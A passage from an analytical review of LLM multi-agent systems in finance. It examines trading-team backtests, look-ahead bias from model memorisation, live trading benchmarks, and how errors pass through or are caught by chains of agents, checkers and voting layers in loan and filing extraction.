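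The team of agents traded stocks in the TOPIX 100, the hundred largest companies on the Japanese market, from September 2023 to November 2025. Each month it bought the stocks with the highest scores and sold short an equal number with the lowest, which means borrowing shares and selling them to profit if the price falls. Every agent ran on GPT-4o. Miyazaki and colleagues tried portfolios of 10 to 50 stocks and repeated the test 50 times for each setting, because the model's answers vary between runs.

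They compared two versions of the team, which differed only in the technical and quantitative agents:

- With broad tasks, the technical agent received a year of daily prices, and the quantitative agent received raw items from the accounts, such as sales and total assets.
- With detailed tasks, software first turned the prices into standard indicators of momentum and volatility, and the accounts into ratios such as return on equity. The agents received the results.

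The next table shows each full team's median Sharpe ratio, followed by how it changed when Miyazaki and colleagues removed one agent. A plus sign means the team did better without that agent.

| Version | 10 stocks | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detailed tasks, full team** | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Without technical | +0.13 | −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.56 | −0.66 |
| Without quantitative | +0.45 | +0.23 | +0.41 | +0.48 | +0.20 |
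| Without qualitative | +0.16 | +0.27 | +0.47 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| Without news | +0.21 | +0.23 | +0.29 | +0.12 | +0.25 |
| Without macro | +0.28 | +0.15 | +0.27 | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| **Broad tasks, full team** | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Without technical | −0.52 | −0.16 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Without quantitative | +0.24 | +0.38 | +0.33 | +0.46 | +0.34 |
| Without qualitative | −0.45 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.13 | +0.26 |
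| Without news | −0.26 | −0.59 | −0.68 | −0.75 | −0.57 |
| Without macro | +0.05 | +0.23 | +0.11 | +0.22 | +0.41 |

Detailed tasks did better at four of the five portfolio sizes, and Miyazaki and colleagues found all four differences statistically significant. Their test compares 50 runs of each version, but every run traded the same 27 months, so the test accounts for the model's randomness and not for luck in the period. The standard error from 27 months of returns is about 0.67 if the ratios are annual, or about 0.19 if they are monthly, as the paper's definition suggests (our arithmetic). The gains from detailed tasks range from 0.08 to 0.26. The difference between two similar portfolios is less noisy than either one's ratio, but the result could still reverse over another two years.

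Removing individual agents also shows where the gain arose. Without the quantitative agent, the two versions differ only in what the technical agent receives. The detailed version then scored 0.04 to 0.20 higher, but the difference was significant at only one portfolio size. Without the technical agent, the versions differ only in what the quantitative agent receives. The detailed version then scored lower at every portfolio size except the smallest, by as much as 0.79. Ready-made ratios from the accounts therefore seem to have helped little by themselves, and may have done some harm.

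In the detailed version, removing any one of the quantitative, qualitative, news or macro agents raised the Sharpe ratio at every portfolio size. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that these agents added noise or repeated information from other agents. An agent's value also depended on the rest of the team. The news agent had the same instructions in both versions, but removing it improved the detailed team's performance and badly hurt the broad team's.

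Part of the explanation may be which findings reach the upper levels. Each agent could write at most 100 Japanese characters, roughly a sentence or two. Miyazaki and colleagues converted the reports into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the sector agent's reports were to those of each analyst. Similarity to the technical reports rose from 0.397 with broad tasks to 0.419 with detailed ones, while similarity to the other agents' reports barely changed. They interpreted this as a sign that technical findings were passed on better. The change is small, and a shared vocabulary does not prove that the findings influenced the scores.

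Both versions had the same seven agents, so the comparison does not directly test whether splitting a job among more agents helps. The versions differed in whether software or a language model calculated the price indicators. A designer could reasonably conclude that software should calculate them before passing them to a language model. The tests that removed agents favour smaller teams. Miyazaki and colleagues did not test the technical agent alone, or one model with all the indicators, and either could have matched the team. They acknowledge that the gain may not come from dividing the task, since later agents may respond better to certain wording.

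They also combined the full team's portfolio with those of the five reduced versions, then mixed the result with the TOPIX 100 index. An even split between the combined portfolio and the index had a higher Sharpe ratio than either alone, after trading costs of 0.1% per transaction. The two had a correlation of only about 0.4, and mixing investments that don't move closely together reduces risk whether or not layers of agents selected them.

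### Short tests on a few stocks

TradingAgents and P1GPT both reported returns far above those of an investor who simply bought the same shares and held them.

| System and period | Stock | System's return | Buy and hold | System's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TradingAgents, January to March 2024 | Apple | 26.6% | −5.2% | 8.21 |
| | Google | 24.4% | 7.8% | 6.39 |
| | Amazon | 23.2% | 17.1% | 5.60 |
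| P1GPT, February to September 2025 | Apple | 16.2% | 2.7% | 3.38 |
| | Google | 31.6% | 4.2% | 2.71 |
| | Tesla | 22.8% | 6.1% | 2.31 |

Neither results table compares the system with a single language model working alone. The other competitors are mechanical rules, such as buying when a short-run average price crosses above a longer-run one. Lu and colleagues claim in their introduction that P1GPT beats single-agent baselines, but they report no such comparison. Xiao and colleagues credit their results to specialised agents and debate, but a single model given the same news and company accounts might have done as well. It would also have cost less to run, since TradingAgents makes 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls for each decision.

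Xiao and colleagues tested only three months because of that expense. They concede that the Sharpe ratios are higher than they expected, and attribute this to the system having few setbacks in that quarter. With a standard error of about 2, a ratio of 8.21 is unlikely to be chance variation around zero, but the error is large enough that the ratio could be very different in another quarter.

The reported returns are also inconsistent. A gain of 26.6% in three months, repeated for a year, would compound to about 157%, but the paper gives Apple's annual return as 30.5%. By our arithmetic, the two returns would match if the test had lasted nearly eleven months. Either the annual returns are wrong or the cumulative returns do not cover the stated period.

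*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews 12 such teams and identifies five common faults, which it finds can turn a reported profit into a loss:

- Look-ahead bias lets the system use information from after the moment of decision.
- Survivorship bias comes from testing on companies already known to have lasted or succeeded.
- Overfitting means adjusting a method until it suits one stretch of history.
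- Some tests ignore trading costs.
- Some cover only one kind of market, such as a long rise.

P1GPT's test illustrates two of these. Lu and colleagues assumed no trading costs, but a strategy that buys and sells once a week at 0.1% per transaction would pay about 10% of its capital a year (our arithmetic). The system also bought at the closing price on the day it made the decision. Lu and colleagues state that the agents saw only earlier information, but a real trader would have to finish the analysis just before the close to get that price.

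Most of the reported advantage of language-model trading strategies disappeared in a longer and broader study called FINSABER, according to a summary by Ren and colleagues. Earlier work typically used three to eight stocks over a few months, while FINSABER tested the strategies on more than 100 stocks over 20 years, including companies that later failed. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when markets fell.

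### Models that already know what happened

Look-ahead bias can also come from the model's memory of the test period. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on five trading systems, all running on GPT-4o, which they say has a training cutoff of October 2023. They ran each system on the NASDAQ-100 companies over two periods, one before the cutoff (April to September 2021) and one after it (July to December 2024). The market rose by similar amounts in both, 13.8% and 13.4%.

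Every system did much worse after the cutoff, with Sharpe ratios falling by 51.5% to 62.2%. FinCon's fell the most. TradingAgents' Sharpe ratio fell by 55.7% and its return by 50.2%. Layering evidently did not protect a team whose agents all ran on the same model and had memorized the same events.

A further test supports memory as the cause. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about past prices and market events, and average accuracy ranged from 85% to 93% depending on the type of question. They also altered the news and prices that the trading systems received. FinMem, a single agent, still made the same prediction 82% of the time. TradingAgents did so 69% of the time, the lowest rate of the five systems, which may mean that a team relies somewhat more on its input.

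The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because two periods with similar market returns can differ in other ways. All five systems were language-model agents, and running a mechanical trading rule over both periods would have shown how much of the fall came from the market itself. Li and colleagues also write that returns become statistically indistinguishable from zero after the cutoff, but their other results contradict this. In a test from July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents had a higher Sharpe ratio than buying and holding on all six assets.

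This last test compares single agents with teams on data the model could not have memorised. We averaged each system's Sharpe ratios over the six assets, with the following results.

| System | Type | Average Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | No model | 0.82 |
| FinMem | Single agent | 0.81 |
| QuantAgent | Single agent | 1.01 |
| FinAgent | Single agent | 1.17 |
| TradingAgents | Team | 1.20 |
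| FinRobot | Team | 1.21 |
| HedgeAgents | Team | 1.39 |

The teams' ratios average 1.27 and the single agents' average 1.00. With one year of data, the standard error on a single asset's ratio is about 1, and averaging over six assets reduces it only somewhat because their prices partly move together. The best single agent scores almost the same as TradingAgents, and on Apple it beat all three teams. HedgeAgents, which leads the table, is an earlier system by Li and colleagues themselves. The designs also differ in their tools, memory and instructions, so even a reliable gap would not be evidence that layering in particular helps.

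Leakage does not explain every impressive backtest. TradingAgents' original test began in January 2024, after the October 2023 cutoff that Li and colleagues give for GPT-4o, one of the models it used. Miyazaki and colleagues chose their test dates to avoid leakage, but they place GPT-4o's cutoff in August 2023. If the October date is right, the first month or two of their 27-month test may overlap with the training data.

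Telling models to ignore later events works poorly. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which models given that instruction still recalled those events, and others in which models worked out disguised company names and dates from small clues. The surest protection is to test models on trading days that have not happened yet.

### Teams and single agents in live markets

Live tests remove look-ahead bias, but none so far isolates the effect of layering, and some don't test the language models. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system whose simulated-money account gained 34.5% from March to August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But during that time the account ran on fixed fallback rules rather than language models. Jia and colleagues didn't compare the versions that used language models until afterwards, when they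 replayed past data.

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, compared a single agent that had a memory with two teams, one based on TradingAgents and the other modelled on a hedge fund. For two months, all three received the same daily news and prices for two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The single agent achieved one of the best results that Qian and colleagues highlight, a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla, compared with 6.00 for holding the shares. The teams took bigger risks, and their returns were high in some cases but more volatile.

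Qian and colleagues conclude that an agent's design mattered more than the model behind it. Yet the single agent's return on Tesla ranged from 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 40.8% with GPT-4.1. Some of the hedge-fund team's agents imitate famous investors, so the designs differ in personality as well as structure, and either could explain a difference in their results.

The closest comparison is *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same models simulated accounts of $10,000 from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each account could trade 17 American stocks and six cryptocurrencies every four hours. In the basic setting, one agent gathered information and traded. In the team setting, a manager called on specialists in trading, news, calculation, analysis and criticism, then passed a plan to an execution agent. The manager saw the portfolio and current prices but had no tools, so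 it depended on the specialists for everything else.

Zhao and colleagues also tested single agents with other additions, including a larger set of tools and a written list of trading rules.

| Model | Single agent | Team | Single agent, more tools | Single agent, trading rules | Team's added drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45% | 5.90% | 5.73% | 5.74% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12% | 3.60% | 7.09% | 5.77% | 0.25 |
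| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.46% | 6.03% | No valid run | 3.50% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.83% | 2.44% | 2.55% | 4.42% | 2.85 |

The team earned more than the basic agent with three of the four models, and its average return across all four was 1.1 percentage points higher. The standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, so the team could easily earn less than the basic agent in another month. The single agent with trading rules averaged 4.9%, slightly more than the team's 4.5%. We calculated the averages and the standard error ourselves. A fifth model, Grok 4.20, has no team result because its run broke down. In one response it requested 1,363 calls to nearly the same function.

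Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the agents collaborated. GPT-5.4's manager relied almost entirely on one specialist, scoring 0.012 out of 1 for role variety. Its team still scored 2.45 points higher than the single agent, a gain that consultation among specialists can hardly explain.

The instructions may explain the teams' higher returns. The team's trading specialist had to offer two to four recommendations by default, and the manager's prompt encouraged it to act on several. Holding more positions in a month when the market rose would tend to raise returns, and it would also be consistent with the larger drawdowns in all four teams. Zhao and colleagues do not report matching the number of tokens or model calls, so the teams may also have used more computation. Each combination of model and setting had only one account.

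A month of trading in one account is very little evidence about returns. In the team setting, pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return 29 times from one day to the next during the test. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days and found that models that did well in one market did not necessarily do well in another. Ren and colleagues mention a live benchmark that first reported that most models failed to beat buying and holding, then reported in a revised version that most succeeded.

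Repeated trials would help, but returns may still be too noisy to distinguish one design from another. *LiveOption* (2026) ran option-trading agents 684 times, removing one input or constraint at a time. No effect on returns was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, when agents could no longer see their own portfolio, their average maximum drawdown rose from 4.4% to 12.4%, with increases for all three models tested.

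## How an error passes from one layer to the next, and when a later layer catches it

Trading returns are too noisy to reveal which agent made a mistake. A false figure in a loan file is easier to trace, because anyone can redo the later calculations with the true one. Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 of it on existing debts, but the extractor agent invents an allowance and reports an income of $6,000.

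### One false figure in several calculations

| Calculation | True income | Invented income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments ÷ income | 30% | 20% | −33% |
| Income left after debts | $2,800 | $4,800 | +71% |
| Income left after debts and $2,000 of living costs | $800 | $2,800 | +250% |

The reported income is 50% too high. This makes debt as a share of income only a third too low, but it makes the amount left after living costs three and a half times what it should be. Subtraction enlarges a percentage error when the result is small compared with the original figures.

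The lender's rule determines whether the error changes the verdict. If the lender accepts debt payments of up to 35% of income, the applicant passes with either figure, so the error has no effect. If the limit is 25%, the false income turns a refusal into an approval. Some errors also cancel out. If an agent reads a company's debt and equity in thousands when the filing gives them in millions, both figures are wrong by a factor of 1,000, but the ratio between them is still correct.

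### Lost doubts and missing facts

The extractor's figure for the allowance may be uncertain. If the extractor writes that income "may be as high as $6,000", the next agent can ask for proof. But if the software accepts only a single number in the "monthly income" field, a guess looks the same as a figure copied from a payslip. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence laundering" in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. They argue that adding a confidence score only partly solves the problem because the score doesn't give the reason for the uncertainty. A score of 0.6 could mean a blurred scan or two payslips that disagree, and these call for different responses.

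Expressions of doubt also get lost when models summarise prose. The best measurements come from medicine, where a "possible" diagnosis may require another test and a definite one may require treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) asked three language models to summarise 1,200 clinical documents for the next clinician. The summaries left out about half of the findings that the researchers had marked. Of the findings they included, 43% to 46% kept their original degree of certainty and 38% to 42% were stated as definite. If each summary kept 44% of the doubts in the previous one, we calculate that only 19% would remain after two handoffs.

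Explicitly telling the models to preserve uncertainty raised the share kept to between 56% and 63%. When asked directly, one of the models could identify the degree of certainty in a short passage 78% of the time, so it often dropped doubts it could recognise. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the software that matched the findings may have counted some reworded ones as missing, and about a third of the phrases marked as doubts said instead that a condition was absent.

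Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the report shows that something is missing. Suppose the extractor gets the income right but leaves out a car loan of $400 a month. The risk agent then calculates a debt share of 30% instead of the true 40%, using two figures that look complete. A form with a compulsory line for car loans would force the extractor to give an answer, although it could be wrong.

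Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured omissions in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain of agents did only as well as the single agent had after about four plays. The rules would have fit in the notes, since the games' designers had stated them within the same limit. But an agent could not pass on a rule it had not yet worked out, and the observations that would have revealed the rule were lost.

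Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured list changed little. Letting them consult the full record of earlier games, while keeping the 300-character limit, recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. The loss may be smaller with a lender's documents, which usually state facts outright. But a pattern such as a slow decline in income across twelve bank statements still has to be worked out, much as in the games.

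### Two favourable signs from one false income

In a team like MASCA, the risk agent and the reward agent would both receive the invented $6,000. The risk agent would report a light debt burden of 20%, when the true figure is 30%, and the reward agent would report that the applicant can easily afford the loan. The agent that combines their reports would then receive two assessments that agree because both rely on the same invented figure.

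For example, suppose two in three applicants are good risks, and each favourable sign is three times as common among good risks as among bad ones. Each favourable sign then triples the odds that an applicant is a good risk.

| Signs counted | Odds of a good risk | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| One | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two, treated as independent | 18 to 1 | 95% |

An invented income is not evidence, so the right estimate is 67% if a 30% debt share is neutral. The German data's cost scale requires 83% for approval, so the lender should decline. One false sign is enough to reverse that decision. The second raises the estimate to at least 90%, so a lender that sends every case below 90% to a human reviewer would no longer send this one. If each report listed the figures behind its conclusion, the combining agent could see that both signs came from the extractor and count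 them once.

Even agents that read intact evidence provide fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent votes is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. For two agents that rely on the same invented income, the correlation is 1 and the formula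 gives one vote.

### Adopting a confident colleague's view

Suppose three agents read a loan file separately. Two find the correct income of $4,000, and one finds $6,000. An immediate vote gives the right answer. But if the agents discuss the file first, and the mistaken one states its figure so firmly that another switches, the vote becomes two to one for $6,000. Later agents can't tell that this majority began as a minority unless the software saved the original answers.

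There is less evidence on this route. In small experiments by Shi and colleagues, agents were less overconfident when they received a signal of the earlier agent's uncertainty, whichever model was tested. This shows that agents respond to expressed confidence, but the experiments did not involve a debate over a disputed figure.

Confidence is also a poor guide to which model is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When they chose the same wrong answer, their confidence still averaged about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The comparison is exploratory and covers very few shared mistakes.

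### The arithmetic of chains and checks

A decision may need several inputs to be right. If each of n inputs is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With eight inputs and an independent 5% chance of misreading each, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. Cutting the error rate to 1% lowers this to 8%. A single agent that reads the same eight inputs equally well has the same 34% chance of an error, so dividing the work does not create this risk. A team does worse only if its handoffs add errors, for instance when the risk agent miscopies an income that the extractor read correctly.

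Independence is a strong assumption, because difficult documents tend to produce several errors at once. In Kulkarni and Kulkarni's sequential pipeline, the best model had an F1 score of 0.903 on the individual fields of company filings. If that meant 90.3% of fields were right and the errors were independent, only 8% of filings would have all 25 fields correct. The reported share is 65%. (The 8% is our arithmetic.)

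Now add a checking layer. Let e be the share of items that are wrong before the check, c the share of those errors that the checker catches and corrects, and f the share of correct items that it spoils. The share wrong afterwards is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

The check helps only if f, the share of correct items it spoils, is below ec ÷ (1 − e), where e is the error rate before the check and c is the share of errors it corrects. With e at 5% and c at 60%, the limit is about 3.2%. A checker that spoils 1% of correct items lowers the error rate from 5% to just under 3%, while one that spoils 5% raises it to 6.75%. The limit is low because there are 19 correct items for every wrong one.

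As the first layer gets more accurate, a checker can spoil fewer correct items before it does more harm than good. If a fifth of the inputs are wrong, a checker that catches 60% of errors can spoil up to 15% of the correct items, but if one in a hundred is wrong, it can spoil only 0.6%. Adding a checker to an already accurate extractor can therefore make the system worse.

A false alarm does damage when the checker replaces a correct figure with its own guess. If the checker instead sends a correct income back for a second reading of the payslip, and that reading agrees with the first, the figure is still right and the lender has only paid for an extra call.

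### Errors that agents share

A second agent catches a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the mathematics for two readers judging the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each reader accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

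p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both readers have the same error rate p, the share of one reader's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing is (1 − p)(1 − ρ). We can use this as an upper limit on c, because someone still has to decide which reader is right. The table uses p = 5% and combines the result with the checker formula.

| Correlation between errors | Errors exposed | Share of correct items the check may spoil |
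|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5.0% |
| 0.26 | 70% | 3.7% |
| 0.36 | 61% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 models, in which simple classifiers used each model's internal activity to predict whether a claim was true. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and at 0.26 between models from different families.

By this arithmetic, pairing models from different families should expose more errors, but the benefit in the tests was small. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a second type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. A model from another family may make mistakes that are more independent of the first model's, but it may also make more mistakes overall.

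Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found more support for mixing model families. They had 37 models solve problems and check solutions, then estimated how much accuracy would improve if only approved answers were used. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of another family. Stronger solvers were also more likely to approve a wrong answer when it came from themselves or another model in their family.

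The two studies' results may differ because their tasks did. Lu and colleagues had the checker rework a problem, and found the largest gains in mathematics and logic, while Gorbett and colleagues used short factual claims. A checker from a second model family might therefore be more useful for checking a debt ratio than for judging whether an employer exists.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%,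 below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Improving the extractor may also make its remaining mistakes harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that how easily a checker can spot errors in an answer depends on the ability of the model that wrote it, and that a larger checker sometimes adds nothing when that model is strong. A better extractor could therefore lower both e and c.

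Software can detect some errors without having the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model about a claim and its opposite, such as "income is above $5,000" and "income is $5,000 or less". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But two agents that both take the invented $6,000 as the income will accept the first claim and reject the second, so this test will not detect their error.

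### Access to the source document

The formula for two readers assumes that each examines the evidence. A manager that doesn't have the payslip usually belongs in the last row of the table, where the correlation is 1 and no errors are exposed. Even a junior agent could catch the invented $6,000 if it has the payslip and some way to reopen the case.

Liu, Kong and Pei prove a general version of this point in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026). A decision-maker that reads all the agents' messages can always do at least as well as one that reads only a digest, because it could produce the digest itself. The proof assumes the reader makes the best possible use of everything it receives. A real model may overlook a payslip on page 90, or the documents may not fit into its context. A practical compromise is to attach a page reference to each figure, so the checker can open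 the original page without reading the whole file.

The note-writing experiment supports the same approach. It suggests that a credit team should write the final summary from both the applicant's documents and the previous agent's summary.

### When layers of voters strengthen a weak signal

Liu, Kong and Pei also ask what happens when a question passes through many layers of voting. The question has two possible answers, such as "good risk" and "bad risk". Agents at the bottom vote, each agent in the next layer takes the majority of b votes, and so on up to a single verdict. Three assumptions complete the model:

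- Each voter's advantage over chance is its bias, μ, which equals twice its accuracy minus 1. An agent that is right 52% of the time has a bias of 0.04.
- Messages can be misread. If a share ε of votes arrive reversed, the bias shrinks by a factor γ = 1 − 2ε at each handoff.
- Voters share errors. With probability ρ, all voters in a group cast the same vote, and otherwise they vote independently.

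Majority voting enlarges a small bias. Three independent voters who are each right 52% of the time have a majority that is right 53% of the time, so the bias grows from 0.04 to 0.06, a factor of 1.5. For five voters the factor is 1.875. Liu, Kong and Pei write this factor as f′(0) and show that, for a weak signal, each layer multiplies the bias by about

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ) × f′(0)).

If α is 1 or less, the signal fades and accuracy falls towards 50% as layers are added. If α is above 1, the signal grows to a ceiling, which is below 100% whenever messages can be misread.

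The result is sensitive to lost information. Take groups of three with a shared-error correlation of 0.36. If 5% of votes arrive reversed, γ is 0.9 and α is 1.19, so the signal grows. If 15% do, γ is 0.7, α is 0.92 and the signal dies out. Groups of five would rescue it, with α at 1.09. (We calculated these cases, and the ones below, from the published formulas.)

Layers can also make good agents less accurate. In the case with 5% of votes reversed, the ceiling on accuracy is about 95%. If agents start at 97%, the first layer of voting lowers accuracy to 96%.

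The model applies equally to true and false signals. If an invented income figure makes each agent more likely to be wrong than right, the bias is negative and the layers strengthen it. For example, if three voters are each right 48% of the time, their majority is right 47% of the time.

In a chain without voting, nothing offsets the misread messages, so L handoffs multiply the original bias by γ^L. With γ at 0.9, a judgement that starts out right 90% of the time is right 79% of the time after three handoffs. Liu, Kong and Pei note that a chain can still help if its steps bring in new evidence. Calling the applicant's employer would do that, but rewriting the risk report would not.

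The team needs more than an α above 1 to beat a single agent with the same budget. Suppose a single agent's bias grows in proportion to its computing budget raised to the power β. While the signal is still weak, the tree of voters beats the single agent only if log α ÷ log b is greater than β. In the first example that ratio is 0.16, so the tree wins only if a single agent's bias grows by less than about 12% each time its budget doubles. The ratio cannot exceed 0.5 in this model.

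The theory helps identify what to measure, but it can't yet predict the accuracy of a particular team. It treats agents as interchangeable voters on one question, while a credit team gives its agents different jobs and lets them write paragraphs. It also uses the same ρ and γ throughout the tree, and its sharp dividing line applies to trees with many layers, whereas MASCA has four. Liu, Kong and Pei tested the theory only in a simulation that followed its own rules, without language models. Kim and colleagues measured how much real teams amplify errors, and Liu, Kong and Pei cite those experiments as broadly consistent with the theory, but the experiments did not estimate ρ and γ.

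### Four designs tested on 10,000 company filings

Kulkarni and Kulkarni's benchmark tests two kinds of check on real documents. Five models each extracted 25 fields from 10,000 filings under four designs. The first two were the sequential pipeline and the supervisor that reassigns low-confidence fields. In the third, a parallel design, separate agents extract financial, governance and pay data, and another agent merges the results. In the fourth, called "reflexive", a verifier tests the extracted figures and returns failures to a correction agent, up to three times.

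The verifier checks whether each value has the right format, whether related values agree, and whether the filing contains evidence for the value. The best-known rule is the balance-sheet identity:

total assets = total liabilities + shareholders' equity.

Suppose a company has assets of $500 million, liabilities of $300 million and equity of $200 million. If an agent misreads the liabilities as $330 million, liabilities plus equity exceed assets by $30 million. Checking that the two sides are equal detects the error without relying on another model's opinion, but it doesn't identify which of the three figures is wrong.

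The check also misses some errors. If the agent takes all three figures from last year's column, or gets all three units wrong by the same factor, the equation still balances. The check doesn't cover revenue or the size of the board. It can also reject correct figures when outside investors own part of a subsidiary, because their stake belongs on the right-hand side of the equation and the check may include only the parent company's shareholders.

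The next table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest scores. We calculated the last column by dividing each design's average input tokens by the average length of a filing.

| Design | F1 | Filings with all 25 fields right | Cost per filing | Filing-lengths of text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.903 | 64.8% | $0.187 | 1.3 |
| Parallel | 0.914 | 67.2% | $0.221 | 1.5 |
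| Supervisor and workers | 0.929 | 71.8% | $0.261 | 1.8 |
| Reflexive | 0.943 | 75.8% | $0.430 | 2.8 |

The designs ranked in the same order by F1 with all five models, but the choice of model mattered more than the design. With Mixtral 8x22B, the reflexive design had an F1 of 0.851, well below the simplest pipeline with Claude.

Designs whose agents read more text did better. All the agents in the sequential pipeline together read only 1.3 times the length of a filing, so most of the later ones must have worked from extracted fields rather than rereading the filing. The agents in the reflexive design read more than twice as much. That design's advantage could come from the verifier's rules, from rereading the filing, or from the extra computation, and the benchmark does not separate these effects.

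In a separate test, the supervisor design outscored the parallel design only when the supervisor could order a second reading of low-confidence fields. Without retries, it scored 0.908, slightly below the parallel design's 0.914. One retry for those fields raised its score to 0.929 and its cost from $0.214 to $0.261. Sending them to a stronger model did marginally better, at 0.931.

The designs also failed in different ways. Kulkarni and Kulkarni examined 500 errors and reported the share due to each cause, including the following.

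| Cause of error | Sequential | Parallel | Supervisor | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to link figures across tables | 28.4% | 12.1% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| Confused a full year with a quarter | 18.2% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 6.4% |
| Wrong unit or scale | 14.7% | 14.2% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Text cut off | 5.8% | 14.7% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Hallucinated value | 4.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Agents failed to coordinate | 0.0% | 8.1% | 12.4% | 14.2% |
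| Misread ambiguous wording | 3.0% | 4.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% |

Hallucinations caused fewer than one error in twenty in every design. Most of the sequential pipeline's errors in the table involve a real number from the wrong place, period or unit. These errors are harder to spot than hallucinations because the number appears in the filing. The reflexive design made far fewer of them.

It typically failed by switching back and forth between two readings of an ambiguous passage and sometimes settling on the less likely one. These errors made up a larger share of the total partly because the design made fewer errors overall, but their number also appears to have grown. Treating F1 as the share of correct fields, we estimate that misread ambiguities rose from 0.3 to 2.2 per 100 fields. When the loop replaces a correct reading with a wrong one, the error counts towards f in the checker formula.

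Repeated checking also takes time. When Kulkarni and Kulkarni raised the load on a fixed set of machines from 1,000 to 100,000 filings a day, time limits cut the correction loops short. The reflexive design's F1 fell from 0.943 to 0.871, the lowest of the four designs. The sequential pipeline's F1 fell only to 0.886.

Several of the published figures are inconsistent. The 500 errors included 125 from each design, so each design's shares should be multiples of 0.8%, but most are not. The paper says that a cheaper version of the supervisor design recovers 89% of the reflexive design's gain at 1.15 times the sequential cost. But its table lists that version with an F1 of 0.924 and a cost of $0.148, which is 52.5% of the gain at 0.79 times the sequential cost. At the listed token prices, the sequential pipeline should cost about $0.48 per filing, more than twice the reported $0.187. Discounts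 for repeated text might explain this, but the paper does not mention any. The relative costs of the designs roughly match their token counts.

The results tables also have no single-call baseline, in which one model reads the filing and fills in all 25 fields. The benchmark can therefore rank four ways of organising a team, but it can't show that any of them beats one model. Kulkarni and Kulkarni argue that long filings make a single call impractical, but they list Gemini 1.5 Pro with a context window of a million tokens, about five times the length of an average annual report. The models date from around January 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

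The filings are public, but the paper gives no link to the experts' annotations, the code or the models' individual answers. Without them, outside researchers cannot resolve the inconsistencies or run the missing baseline on the same test.

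## Experiments that follow or plant an error

Researchers can measure the rates used in the formulas for chains and checks in two ways. They can follow errors that arise naturally, which in loan files would mean searching every agent's report for wrong incomes. They can also plant an error, for instance by changing one applicant's income from $4,000 to $6,000, and see whether the verdict changes.

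Researchers who follow natural errors can learn how common they are, but not what the team would have decided without them. Planting an error lets researchers compare decisions with and without it, provided they also run the unaltered case more than once to see how many decisions change by chance. In finance experiments, most planted errors come from simulated attackers, who choose them to do damage, so they may spread differently from accidental misreadings.

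### Following errors through 500 chains

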